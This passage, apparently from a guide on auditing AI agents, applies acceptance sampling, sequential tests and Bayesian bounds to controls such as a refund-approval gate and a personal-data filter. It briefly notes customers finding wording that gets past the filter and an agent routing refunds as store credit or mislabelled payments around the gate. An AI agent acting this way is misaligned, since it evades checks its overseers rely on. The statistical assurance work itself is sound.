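| Refunds in the period | Deviations at a rate of 1 percent | Clean sample needed | Share of refunds reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95 percent |
| 500 | 5 | 225 | 45 percent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26 percent |
| 5,000 | 50 | 290 | 5.8 percent |
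| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 0.03 percent |

Reviewing a fixed percentage of records is therefore a poor policy. One percent of the company's large refunds is 50, enough to rule out only rates of 5.8 percent or more. One percent of its million trajectories is 10,000, more than three times the number needed to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent.

*Audit Sampling* advises auditors to treat any population above 5,000 as infinite. This works well for the rates that auditors usually tolerate, because 59 items are about 1 percent of 5,000, but less well for stricter claims. A rate of 0.1 percent would mean 5 unapproved refunds in the quarter, and the company could rule that out with 2,253 clean refunds, about 25 percent fewer than the 2,995 needed for an infinite population. To rule out even one unapproved refund, it would have to review 4,750 of the 5,000, because a sample of n items from a population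 of N misses a single deviation with probability 1 − n/N.

These smaller sample sizes are enough only for a claim about the 5,000 refunds themselves. A claim about how the gate would treat future refunds under the same conditions needs the full sample size from the formula for independent results.

### An example with trained agents

Researchers also use these methods to test AI agents before deployment. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for agents that a customer buys from an outside vendor and cannot inspect. The paper tries the test on small neural networks that learned to control simulated robots by trial and error. These agents are far simpler than a language model, but the sampling mathematics is the same.

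An agent passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. A run counts as a failure if the agent either fails at its task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. GS and colleagues calculate that 45 runs are enough if none fail, as in the table above, and that 77 are needed if one fails. They nevertheless ran each agent 10,000 times in each setting, which was practical because they used a simulator. The runs are also independent because the software resets everything and draws new random conditions before each one, which a company sampling real customer refunds cannot do.

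One agent, which controlled a four-legged robot, had no safety failures in 10,000 runs, and GS and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.04 percent on its failure rate. The same result would have given a bound of about 0.02 percent if they had tested only one setting, but they tested each agent at nine combinations of noise in its sensors and movements. If each of the nine bounds had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, at least one could easily be wrong. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10 percent equally among the nine bounds so that all of them hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. With this correction, ruling out a 5 percent failure rate takes 88 runs without a failure per setting instead of 45.

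A company that attests to several controls at once needs a larger sample for each one. Lonkar points out that separate 95 percent bounds for several requirements don't give 95 percent confidence that all the bounds hold. If the company wants to claim that each of ten controls fails less than 1 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence in the whole statement, it needs 528 clean opportunities for each control instead of 299.

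A bound also applies only to the conditions the sample covered. The robot agent had no safety failures in a simulator without any disturbance. When GS and colleagues simulated an attack by slightly altering the agent's sensor readings, it had 48 safety failures in 10,000 runs, a rate more than ten times the upper bound from the undisturbed runs.

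## Allowing for deviations without failing a good control

If a company passes a control only when the sample contains no deviations, even a control that works far better than it needs to can fail because of a single deviation. The company can avoid this by reviewing more trajectories and allowing a few deviations among them.

The refund gate acts in only 1 trajectory in 200. Suppose the company also has a filter that acts in every trajectory, checking the agent's closing message for other customers' personal data. Each trajectory is then one opportunity, and the quarter contains a million of them. The company sets the tolerable rate at 0.1 percent, for which the clean-sample formula requires 2,995 trajectories.

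### The chance of passing at each deviation rate

An operating characteristic curve shows how likely a control is to pass at each possible true deviation rate. Ideally, the curve would stay at 100 percent up to the tolerable rate and then drop straight to zero. With a sample, it slopes down gradually from 100 percent at a deviation rate of zero.

To calculate the curve, suppose reviewers check n trajectories and the acceptance number is c. The chance of finding exactly d deviations is C(n, d) p^d (1 − p)^(n − d), where p is the true deviation rate and C(n, d) counts combinations, as in the hypergeometric formula. The control passes if d is anything from 0 to c, so

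P(pass) = sum over d = 0, …, c of C(n, d) p^d (1 − p)^(n − d)

When c is 0, this reduces to the clean-sample formula, (1 − p)^n. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that samples 52 items and has an acceptance number of 3. The plan passes 99.8 percent of lots in which 1 percent of items are defective, 74 percent of lots with 5 percent defective and 11.5 percent of lots with 12 percent defective.

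NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines two points that inspectors mark on the curve. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a defect rate low enough that the producer wants nearly all lots with that rate to pass, and the false-fail risk is the share of those lots that fail. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is a defect rate high enough that the customer wants almost no lots with that rate to pass, and the false-pass risk is the share of those lots that pass.

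The filter's LTPD is the tolerable rate of 0.1 percent. The company chooses an AQL, say 0.01 percent, based on how well it thinks the filter works. A filter with a rate between the two is good enough to certify, but the plan doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

### Two plans for the same filter

Suppose the filter's true deviation rate is 0.01 percent, a tenth of the allowed maximum. A sample of 2,995 trajectories contains no deviations with probability 0.9999^2,995, or 74 percent. The company would therefore fail this filter about 26 percent of the time.

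For a fairer plan, the company needs a sample size and an acceptance number that keep both risks low. NIST writes this as two equations, one for each point on the curve, and notes that they have no simple direct solution. A computer can instead try different acceptance numbers. For each one, it finds the smallest sample that keeps the false-pass risk to at most 5 percent when the deviation rate is 0.1 percent, then calculates the false-fail risk when the rate is 0.01 percent.

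- With no deviations allowed, the sample is 2,995 and the false-fail risk is 26 percent.
- With one allowed, the sample is 4,742 and the risk is 8 percent.
- With two allowed, the sample is 6,294 and the risk is 2.6 percent.

The plan that allows two deviations is the first to keep both risks at or below 5 percent. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, a sample of 6,294 contains 6.3 deviations on average. The chances of finding zero, one and two deviations are 0.18, 1.16 and 3.65 percent, so the filter passes just under 5 percent of the time. At a true rate of 0.01 percent, those chances are 53.3, 33.5 and 10.6 percent, so the filter passes 97.4 percent of the time.

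| True deviation rate | Chance of passing: 2,995 trajectories, none allowed | Chance of passing: 6,294 trajectories, two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 74 percent | 97 percent |
| 0.02 percent | 55 percent | 87 percent |
| 0.05 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.03 percent |

The larger sample takes about 525 hours to review, compared with 250 for the smaller one. A filter with a rate of 0.05 percent, only twice as good as required, would still fail the test 61 percent of the time. To pass that filter 95 percent of the time without raising the risk of a false pass, the company would need about 31,400 trajectories and an acceptance number of 22.

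### The upper bound when reviewers find deviations

A company that finds deviations can still state an upper bound on the deviation rate. If reviewers find k deviations in n trajectories, the company sets c equal to k in the formula for passing and finds the value of p at which the result is 5 percent. At that rate, a sample would have k or fewer deviations only 1 time in 20. This value of p is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial formula rather than an approximation.

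| Deviations found | Approximate bound | Exact bound, 300 reviewed | Exact bound, 3,000 reviewed | Sample needed for a bound of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.99 percent | 0.10 percent | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.57 percent | 0.16 percent | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.08 percent | 0.21 percent | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.56 percent | 0.26 percent | 7,752 |

If reviewers find two deviations in 3,000 trajectories, the upper bound is 0.21 percent, so the company can't claim a rate below 0.1 percent even though the observed rate is 0.07 percent. The last column contains the same sample sizes as the plans above because a control passes exactly when its upper bound is at or below the tolerable rate. The two calculations assume that deviations are independent, which they are not if they share one cause.

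### The argument over zero-acceptance plans

Many inspectors nevertheless prefer an acceptance number of zero. In *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling*, Levinson (2018) argues that inspection adds no value to a product, so companies should do as little of it as the customer's requirements allow. A zero-acceptance plan requires far less inspection than the standard American tables, and Levinson considers it viable when a supplier is extremely confident in its quality.

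To pass 95 percent of the time, a control's deviation rate must be at most about 1/58 of the tolerable rate. For the filter, that is at most 1 deviation in about 58,000 trajectories. Some fully automated controls may be that reliable, but the refund gate probably isn't.

*Statistical Quality Control* is more critical, saying that people who chose to allow zero defects without statistical analysis often did so under the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. In one of its examples, a plan checks 5 items from each lot of 50 and allows no defects. When 4 percent of the product is defective, the plan rejects 18.5 percent of lots, but the share of defective items in the accepted lots only falls to 3.6 percent.

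In a published comment on Levinson's article, Anthony Chirico explains that American procurement moved from the LTPD to the AQL during the Second World War, when the government was buying 20 million identical items from more than 50 suppliers. Officials thought zero-acceptance plans were unfair because they rejected small suppliers' goods more often than equally good ones from large suppliers. Chirico defends these plans as a way to protect the customer and says it is improper to give them an AQL because they give the producer no guarantee.

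A company can protect its customers without requiring zero deviations in the sample. Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for the US reactor programme, used the military's sampling plans but had buyers choose among them by LTPD instead of AQL. This was meant to assure the quality of each lot rather than a long-term average, but many of the plans still allowed defects. In the filter example, both plans pass a control 5 percent of the time when its deviation rate equals the tolerable rate. When the rate is higher, the plan that allows two deviations is less likely to pass the control.

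A zero-acceptance plan may not save work, because the company has to act when a sample fails. Suppose it then reviews every refund in the quarter. NIST gives the average number of items checked under such a policy as n + (1 − P)(N − n), where n is the sample size, P is the chance of passing and N is the size of the population. For the refund gate, N is 5,000 and the tolerable rate is 1 percent. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a plan that samples 290 refunds and allows no deviations requires about 1,500 reviews on average. A plan that samples 602 refunds and allows two deviations requires about 670.

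Zero acceptance therefore makes sense when the control is almost perfect, or when a single deviation would make the company withdraw its claim. In other cases, allowing a few deviations usually costs less and is less likely to fail a good control. The company must still investigate and disclose each deviation. Where a defect could cause a safety hazard, the Hanford standard recommends checking every item instead of sampling.

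### Reviewing one trajectory at a time

Under a fixed plan, reviewers read all 6,294 trajectories even if the first 500 contain ten deviations. Sequential testing lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The test compares two hypotheses, here a bad filter with a deviation rate of 0.1 percent and a good one with a rate of 0.01 percent. After each trajectory, the reviewer updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far with the bad filter divided by their probability with the good one. The ratio starts at 1. A deviation is ten times as likely with the bad filter, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. A clean trajectory is slightly less likely with the bad filter, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991.

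The company sets the limits for stopping from the two risks it will accept, as *Sequential Acceptance Testing* explains. If both are 5 percent, the filter passes when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and fails when it rises to 0.95/0.05, or 19. Here is a run in which reviewers find one deviation, in trajectory 1,001:

| Trajectories reviewed | Deviations so far | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
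|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.41 | Continue |
| 1,001 | 1 | 4.1 | Continue |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.67 | Continue |
| 5,828 | 1 | 1/19 | Pass |

If trajectory 1,501 had been a second deviation, the ratio would have risen to about 26 and the filter would have failed immediately. With no deviations, it would have passed after 3,270 trajectories. This is about half as many as the fixed plan with two allowed deviations requires, and only 9 percent more than the zero-acceptance plan that wrongly fails a good filter 26 percent of the time. For a filter with a true rate of 0.01 percent, the test takes roughly 4,000 trajectories on average.

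ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), an international standard, says that a sequential plan has the smallest average sample among plans with similar risks. It puts the savings over a single fixed sample at up to 85 percent, for batches of very good quality. But an unlucky run can be long. With two deviations spaced far enough apart, the filter would not pass until trajectory 8,386. To limit such runs, the standard sets a maximum sample size in advance and adjusts the plan's limits to allow for it. It also warns that inspectors misunderstand sequential rules more easily and that managers can't predict the workload.

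The British Standards Institution's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* says the method can also suit an isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10 percent. The filter's records for the quarter meet both conditions. The company should shuffle the trajectories before the review, because reviewers who read them in date order and stopped after 3,270 would have seen only the first few hours of the quarter.

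### Enlarging a sample that failed

A company whose sample fails may be tempted to allow for deviations after the fact. Suppose it planned to review 2,995 trajectories and allow no deviations, but it finds one. The table of bounds shows that one deviation in 4,742 trajectories would also support a claim of less than 0.1 percent, so the company reviews another 1,747, finds no deviations in them and certifies the filter.

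Extending the sample after a deviation raises the risk of a false pass. A filter with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes the original test 5 percent of the time. The first sample contains exactly one deviation 15 percent of the time, and the next 1,747 trajectories are then clean 17 percent of the time. Together these add 2.6 percentage points, for a total risk of 7.6 percent. The risk rises to 9.4 percent if the company would also continue to 6,294 trajectories after two deviations, and to 10.8 percent if it would continue to 7,752 after three. With no limit on extensions, a filter exactly at the tolerable rate would eventually pass.

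Each bound would be correct for a company that had chosen that sample size in advance. But this company extends its sample only after a fail, so the extra reviews can turn fails into passes but not the reverse. Throwing away the failed sample and drawing a new one is worse. With up to five attempts, each with a 5 percent risk of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 23 percent.

ISO forbids inspectors to switch from one type of plan to another during an inspection, because the risks may change drastically if the results influence the rule for passing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, told auditors in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) to consult a statistician before expanding a sample, or before continuing to test one that already had too many deviations. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) says more generally that auditors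 should consult a sampling specialist when they apply complex statistical concepts.

A second sample is fine if the plan allows for it from the start and sets its acceptance numbers to keep the overall risk low. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for a lot of 1,000 items. The inspector checks 88 and accepts the lot if at most one is defective, or rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the total across both samples is at most four. If 5 percent of the items are defective, the lot passes 7.8 percent of the time, the same as under a single plan with 134 items and three allowed defects.

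If the company doesn't know in advance how often it will look at the results, it can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that remain valid at every look. One way to construct it is to invert Wald's ratio, so that it measures how much more likely the results are at a rate of 0.01 percent than at 0.1 percent. Each clean trajectory multiplies the inverted ratio by 0.9999/0.999, and each deviation divides it by 10.

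If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1, which is exactly 1. The expected value of the ratio therefore stays at 1, however many trajectories the reviewers read. Because the ratio also starts at 1 and is never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 at that rate. If it reaches 20, the company can rule out a rate of 0.1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, no matter how often it checked the ratio or why it stopped sampling. To get a full upper bound, the company runs the same test for every possible rate, each time against a rate one tenth as high, and reports the highest rate not ruled out.

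Keeping the option to extend the sample requires some extra reviews. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes 3,327 clean trajectories instead of 2,995, or 5,885 with one deviation instead of 4,742. A company that might want to extend its sample should choose this method at the outset, because it can't switch to it after seeing a bad result.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A failed sample doesn't prove that a control is bad. The zero-acceptance plan rejects a control after one deviation in 2,995 trajectories, but a good filter produces that result about a fifth of the time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse after a change, addresses this by adding a third verdict.

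The software runs an agent many times on the same task and calculates a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85 percent and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90 percent. The verdict is inconclusive because the interval extends from about 79 to 96 percent. At the same success rate, the verdict is still inconclusive with 100 runs, but with 200 runs the lower limit is just above 85 percent and the agent passes.

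The third verdict is a good idea for attestations too, because it separates evidence of a bad control from a lack of evidence. But it can also lead users to make the mistake of enlarging a sample until it passes. When a result is inconclusive, the software displays how many more runs the user needs. A user who goes from 50 runs to 100 and then 200, applying the ordinary interval each time, has a higher chance of a false pass than the stated confidence level allows for.

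AgentAssay also offers Wald's test, which controls the risks when the user stops early. Bhardwaj compared it with a fixed sample of 100 runs, using four language models and three types of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. Wald's test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78 percent fewer than the fixed sample. But the agents succeeded in every run, so the test always reached its passing limit after the same number of runs. The comparison therefore measured the reduction in runs in the best case and could not show whether the shorter test catches an agent that has become worse. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still in preparation.

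The 22 runs were also enough only because the test was meant to detect a large drop in the success rate, about ten percentage points. By the clean-sample formula, 22 successes in a row give an upper bound of about 13 percent on the failure rate.

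## What 95 percent confidence says about past and future runs

If reviewers check 2,995 trajectories for leaks of personal data and find none, the company can state with 95 percent confidence that its filter's deviation rate is below 0.1 percent. The sample alone does not show that the filter will keep working next quarter, or even that there is a 95 percent chance that its rate is below 0.1 percent now, though a board member may conclude both from the company's statement.

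### What the 95 percent refers to

The confidence level limits how often a bad filter would pass. It doesn't give the probability that a filter that passed is bad, because that also depends on how common bad filters are. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, note that people commonly base decisions on either kind of confidence, although the two mean radically different things.

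The difference is clearest when other evidence settles the question. Suppose a random sample of 299 large refunds contains no deviations, so the company claims with 95 percent confidence that the refund gate's deviation rate is below 1 percent. It then learns from the approvers' messages that 100 of the quarter's 5,000 refunds went out without approval, a rate of 2 percent. The company was unlucky, since only about 1 sample in 500 would miss all 100 of those refunds. Its calculation was still correct, but the probability that the rate is below 1 percent is now zero.

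### Starting from a belief about the filter

The company can calculate a probability for the filter itself using Bayes' theorem, which combines the evidence with a starting belief, called a prior. Suppose the filter's deviation rate is either 0.1 percent (bad) or 0.01 percent (good), and the company considers the two equally likely.

Reviewers first check 59 trajectories, the top of the range that the large audit firms' usual settings imply, and find no deviations. A bad filter produces this result with probability 0.999^59, or 94.3 percent, and a good one with probability 0.9999^59, or 99.4 percent. Because the starting odds were even, the probability that the filter is bad is now

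94.3 / (94.3 + 99.4) = 48.7 percent

The company has learned almost nothing about which filter it has, because either one would nearly always pass such a short test. The sample rules out a rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the company never thought the rate was that high.

After 2,995 clean trajectories, the two probabilities are 5.0 and 74.1 percent, so the chance that the filter is bad falls to 6.3 percent. This is close to the 5 percent the board member had in mind, but only because of the starting belief. The table shows the results for other starting beliefs.

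| Starting probability that the filter is bad | After 59 clean trajectories | After 2,995 clean trajectories | Clean trajectories needed to reach 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9.5 percent | 0.7 percent | 830 |
| 50 percent | 49 percent | 6 percent | 3,270 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 38 percent | 5,710 |

Suppose 90 of 100 filters are bad. If reviewers check 2,995 trajectories for each filter and allow no deviations, about 4.5 of the bad filters and 7.4 of the 10 good ones pass. The test rejects 95 percent of the bad filters, but about 38 percent of the filters that pass are bad.

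### The objection that the starting belief is arbitrary

A company that wants to certify its filter could adopt the belief in the top row, which would cut the number of reviews from 5,710 to 830. The starting belief may hardly matter when there is a lot of data, but Zhao and colleagues warn that conclusions are very sensitive to it when there are few or no failures. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, add that assessors are often advised, even in regulatory documents, to choose a belief that is plausible or mathematically convenient. The calculation may then be correct, but it rests on premises the assessors can't justify.

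A uniform belief, which treats every deviation rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, may seem neutral, and it makes the board member's reading almost exactly right. After 299 clean refunds, a company that started with this belief would put the probability of a rate below 1 percent at 95.1 percent. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the uniform belief and the classical method require test distances that differ by just one mile.

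But a uniform belief is pessimistic, and few companies that held it would switch on the gate. Before anyone has reviewed a refund, it implies a 99 percent chance that the gate fails more than 1 time in 100, and a 50 percent chance that it fails more than half the time.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this objection. The company commits only to a few claims about the control that it can defend, such as at least a 50 percent chance that the filter's deviation rate is 0.01 percent or lower. It then uses whichever starting belief consistent with those claims leads to the least favourable conclusion.

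Zhao and colleagues prove that with one such commitment, the worst belief puts all its probability on just two rates. Suppose the company wants to claim a rate of at most 0.1 percent, and the sample is clean. The worst belief puts the favourable half of the probability at exactly 0.01 percent, because any lower rate would fit the clean sample better and make the claim look stronger. It puts the other half just above 0.1 percent, because lower rates would satisfy the claim and higher rates would fit the clean sample less well.

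This is practically the same as the example with two filters, so the 6 percent chance of a bad filter after 2,995 clean trajectories is not just a result of simplifying the example. If the company can defend its one commitment, the probability that the rate is at most 0.1 percent is at least about 94 percent, whatever else the company believes about the rate.

The commitment still makes a large difference. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires only 69 million if the assessors are 90 percent sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if they are 10 percent sure. However, a critic can now challenge one number instead of a whole curve. To support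 that number, Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence such as separate safety systems simple enough to verify, and the record of similar systems.

The method also limits what the company can claim. If the company's only commitment concerns a rate of 0.01 percent, no number of clean trajectories will let it claim a lower rate, because that commitment doesn't rule out a rate of exactly 0.01 percent. The method also becomes much stricter after failures. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, cars have caused 43 deaths, and the method requires about 79 billion miles to support a claim, while the classical method requires 5 billion for the same claim.

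### A finished quarter and a continuing process

The company might want to know how many of last quarter's refunds skipped approval, or how reliable its refund process is. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes between enumerative studies, which describe a fixed set of items, and analytic studies, which guide decisions about the process that produced them. Testing samples from a shipload of ore to set its price is an enumerative study, while comparing two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant next year is an analytic one.

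Deming tells them apart by asking what would happen if someone examined every item. This would answer an enumerative question completely, apart from errors in the examination, but would leave an analytic question open. If the company reviews all 5,000 large refunds and finds that each had approval, the quarter's deviation rate is zero, and the company doesn't need a confidence level. But it still doesn't know how likely the gate is to fail in future. If each refund is an independent trial of an unchanged gate, 5,000 clean results give an upper bound of 0.06 percent on the gate's failure rate at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the next 5,000 refunds would include an average of three without approval.

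Even this bound assumes that conditions stay the same. Deming argues that no statistical method can extend a result beyond the conditions of the test, and that the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study cannot be computed. He quotes a letter from a large airline promising that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asks how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet.

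Only knowledge of the subject can fill this gap. In another of Deming's examples, two years of tests on a railway showed little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore in each car. The result was useful for planning because the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that the pattern would continue, which the statistics could not establish. For the refund gate, the company would need similar knowledge to conclude that the software, the approvers and the customers' requests will stay much the same. The model behind the agent may change even within a quarter.

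The approvers at the refund gate could also become careless, even if nobody changes the software. The PCAOB's model audit report warns that "the degree of compliance with the policies or procedures may deteriorate". A sample provides no evidence about behaviour that changes after the review ends. An attestation should therefore use the past tense, as in "The gate operated effectively from 1 July to 28 September", because customers may take "the gate is effective" as assurance about October, which the sample can't support.

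### The chance that the next runs are clean

The company may want to know how likely the next batch of refunds is to contain no deviations if conditions stay the same. With a uniform starting belief, it can calculate this in three steps.

Averaging the clean-sample formula, (1 − p)^n, over all deviation rates from 0 to 1 gives the chance that n refunds are all clean:

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance that those n refunds and the next m are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m are clean, given that the first n were:

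P(next m clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. After 299 clean refunds, the next 299 have about an even chance of all being clean, and all 5,000 in the next quarter have about a 6 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance of a clean quarter, the company would need about 95,000 clean refunds, or 19 quarters' worth.

These figures are consistent with the 95.1 percent probability that the deviation rate is below 1 percent. A gate with a rate of 0.5 percent is below that limit but still lets through about 25 unapproved refunds in a quarter.

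*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so 1,000 clean hours give an even chance of another 1,000. The formula assumes a flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic.

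So they also asked what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 percent. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the starting belief.

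Claiming complete ignorance doesn't solve the problem, because ignorance can be expressed in more than one way. Suppose all 5,000 refunds in one quarter were clean. If the company starts with a uniform belief about the deviation rate per refund, the chance that the next quarter will also be clean is 50 percent. If it instead treats each quarter as one trial and starts with a uniform belief about the chance of a clean quarter, the answer is 67 percent. This comes from the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) with n = 1, which Littlewood and Strigini apply to a development method with n successes in n projects.

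The conservative method can do better if the company can defend a starting probability that the control has no faults. A faultless control never deviates, so even a modest chance of this supports predictions about long periods. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a starting probability of 67 percent is enough for at least 90 percent confidence that the next period will be clean, if it contains as many uses of the control as the clean period before it. For 95 percent confidence, the starting probability must be 82 percent, or about 92 percent if the next period contains five times as many uses.

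These are worst cases over all the failure rates a faulty control might have. A control with a very high rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would probably survive the next period too. The most damaging rate lies in between. With a starting probability of 82 percent and 5,000 clean refunds, it is about 1 failure in 6,700 refunds.

The worst belief also depends on the prediction, so a company can't work it out for one claim and reuse it for another. An assessor who specifies less of the belief needs more clean uses. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean uses justify a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also be clean. With a complete uniform belief, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this belief gives to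 three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, the answer rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

A single failure proves that the control is not faultless. If the company's guarantee relied only on the control being faultless, the probability it can guarantee for a future period without failures then drops to zero, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) pointed out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. To keep any guarantee, the company also needs evidence that a faulty control would fail only rarely.

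An 82 percent chance of having no faults might be defensible for a simple rule that blocks every refund above $500, but it is much harder to defend for a gate that relies on people and an approval service. Bishop and colleagues treat how much confidence good engineering should give as a separate problem, and describe two examples of expensive, carefully checked software that was much worse than expected. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

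These predictions also cover a number of uses rather than a length of time, so they run out sooner if the agent gets busier. Bishop and colleagues calculate this effect for a growing fleet of cars. If the refund gate's traffic had instead grown steadily from zero over the 90-day quarter and kept growing at the same pace, the next 5,000 refunds would arrive in about 37 days.

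## How far one trajectory speaks for another

The sample sizes so far rest on the assumption that each reviewed trajectory is a separate piece of evidence. For some computer programs, auditors instead assume that the program handles every transaction the same way, so one test can cover a whole year. Which assumption fits a control on an AI agent depends on how the control works and what the trajectories have in common.

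### When one test is enough

The PCAOB lets auditors "benchmark" an automated control. They test it once to set a baseline, and in later years, instead of testing it again, they confirm that it has not changed.

A clerk who checks 5,000 refunds may get tired or distracted, so ten correct checks are weak evidence about the other 4,990. A fully automated check doesn't have these lapses. The Journal of Accountancy calls this the "inherent consistency of IT processing" and says it may allow auditors to test less. If a program treats all refunds of one kind identically, testing a second refund of that kind adds no evidence.

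The control must also be the same one the auditors tested. They can check this by looking at when the company compiled the programs it now uses. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code, because changes are then unlikely.

Finally, the systems around the control must be sound. Auditors have to keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations, so benchmarking shifts some of the work to those tests. The control's data matters too. A program that calculates interest will give wrong results if its table of rates is wrong, even if the code hasn't changed. A control designed for positive amounts may stop working once negative amounts appear in the file. For these reasons, the PCAOB tells auditors to set a new baseline from time to time.

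Suppose the refund gate is ordinary code that blocks any refund above $500 without a matching approval. The agent is unpredictable, but the gate responds only to the payment order it receives. A few tests could cover every branch of the code: a $700 refund with approval, one without, one of exactly $500, and one that arrives while the approval service is down. If the gate passes, and the company has records showing that the code and the $500 limit didn't change all quarter, it has good reason not to sample the code's decisions. It would still need evidence about the approvers, who can become careless, and about payments that bypass the gate. The agent might also do something the programmers never considered, such as issuing the refund as store credit.

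A filter that relies on a language model is also fully automated, but it may give different answers to the same message. Even if it always repeated its answers, it would have no short list of branches to test, so a correct decision about one message is limited evidence about the next. Changes are also harder to rule out. A vendor's control over the source code protects customers who run the software on their own computers, but a provider that hosts a model can use the same control to replace it overnight. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay describes a scenario in which an agent sends 93 percent of support tickets to the right place on Monday and 71 percent on Wednesday, because the provider has silently updated the model. The company therefore has to sample the filter's decisions.

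In some gates, code enforces the approval rule while a model decides which payments count as refunds. If the model labels a $900 refund as a price adjustment, the code lets it through without approval. A few tests can show that the code blocks every unapproved payment labelled "refund", but only a sample can show how often the labels are right. That sample must come from all payments above $500, because the mislabelled refunds are among those the gate let through. If the model mislabels 1 refund in 200 and none of the mislabelled refunds has an approval, the deviation rate is 0.5 percent even if the code works perfectly.

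### What makes trajectories dependent

Two trajectories are independent if learning the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of a deviation in the other. An agent that makes fresh random choices in each run can produce trajectories as independent as two coin tosses. Two trajectories are dependent when something the reviewers don't know about affects both.

A flaw in the agent's instructions, for example, can affect every customer. A customer who finds wording that gets past the filter may use it in every later conversation. If the approval service fails, all refunds in that hour may go wrong.

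Agents that reuse stored answers can repeat one fault many times. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that save the result of a multi-step problem and reuse it for later questions. When the underlying facts changed, the system kept giving the old answer. Under two common rules for discarding saved answers, each such episode produced about 1,350 wrong answers on average. Counting these as 1,350 independent failures would greatly overstate the evidence about the agent, as would counting 1,350 correct answers from one saved result as independent successes.

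Steps within a run depend on each other as well. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's safety as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends on the current one. It describes runs that end in a violation even though a system that checks each action separately would probably approve every step. Ten clean tool calls in one run are therefore not ten independent observations. Counting each run as one observation removes this problem, but not the dependence between runs.

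### The design effect

Suppose the quarter's million trajectories come from 50,000 customers, with 20 each. Reviewers find it quicker to read all of a customer's trajectories together, so they pick about 150 customers at random and review all 2,995 of their trajectories. They find no leaks of personal data.

Each trajectory scores 1 if the filter deviates and 0 if it doesn't. If the deviation rate is p, each score has variance v = p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two trajectories from the same customer. When deviations are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that the filter deviates in a second trajectory from a customer, given that it did in the first.

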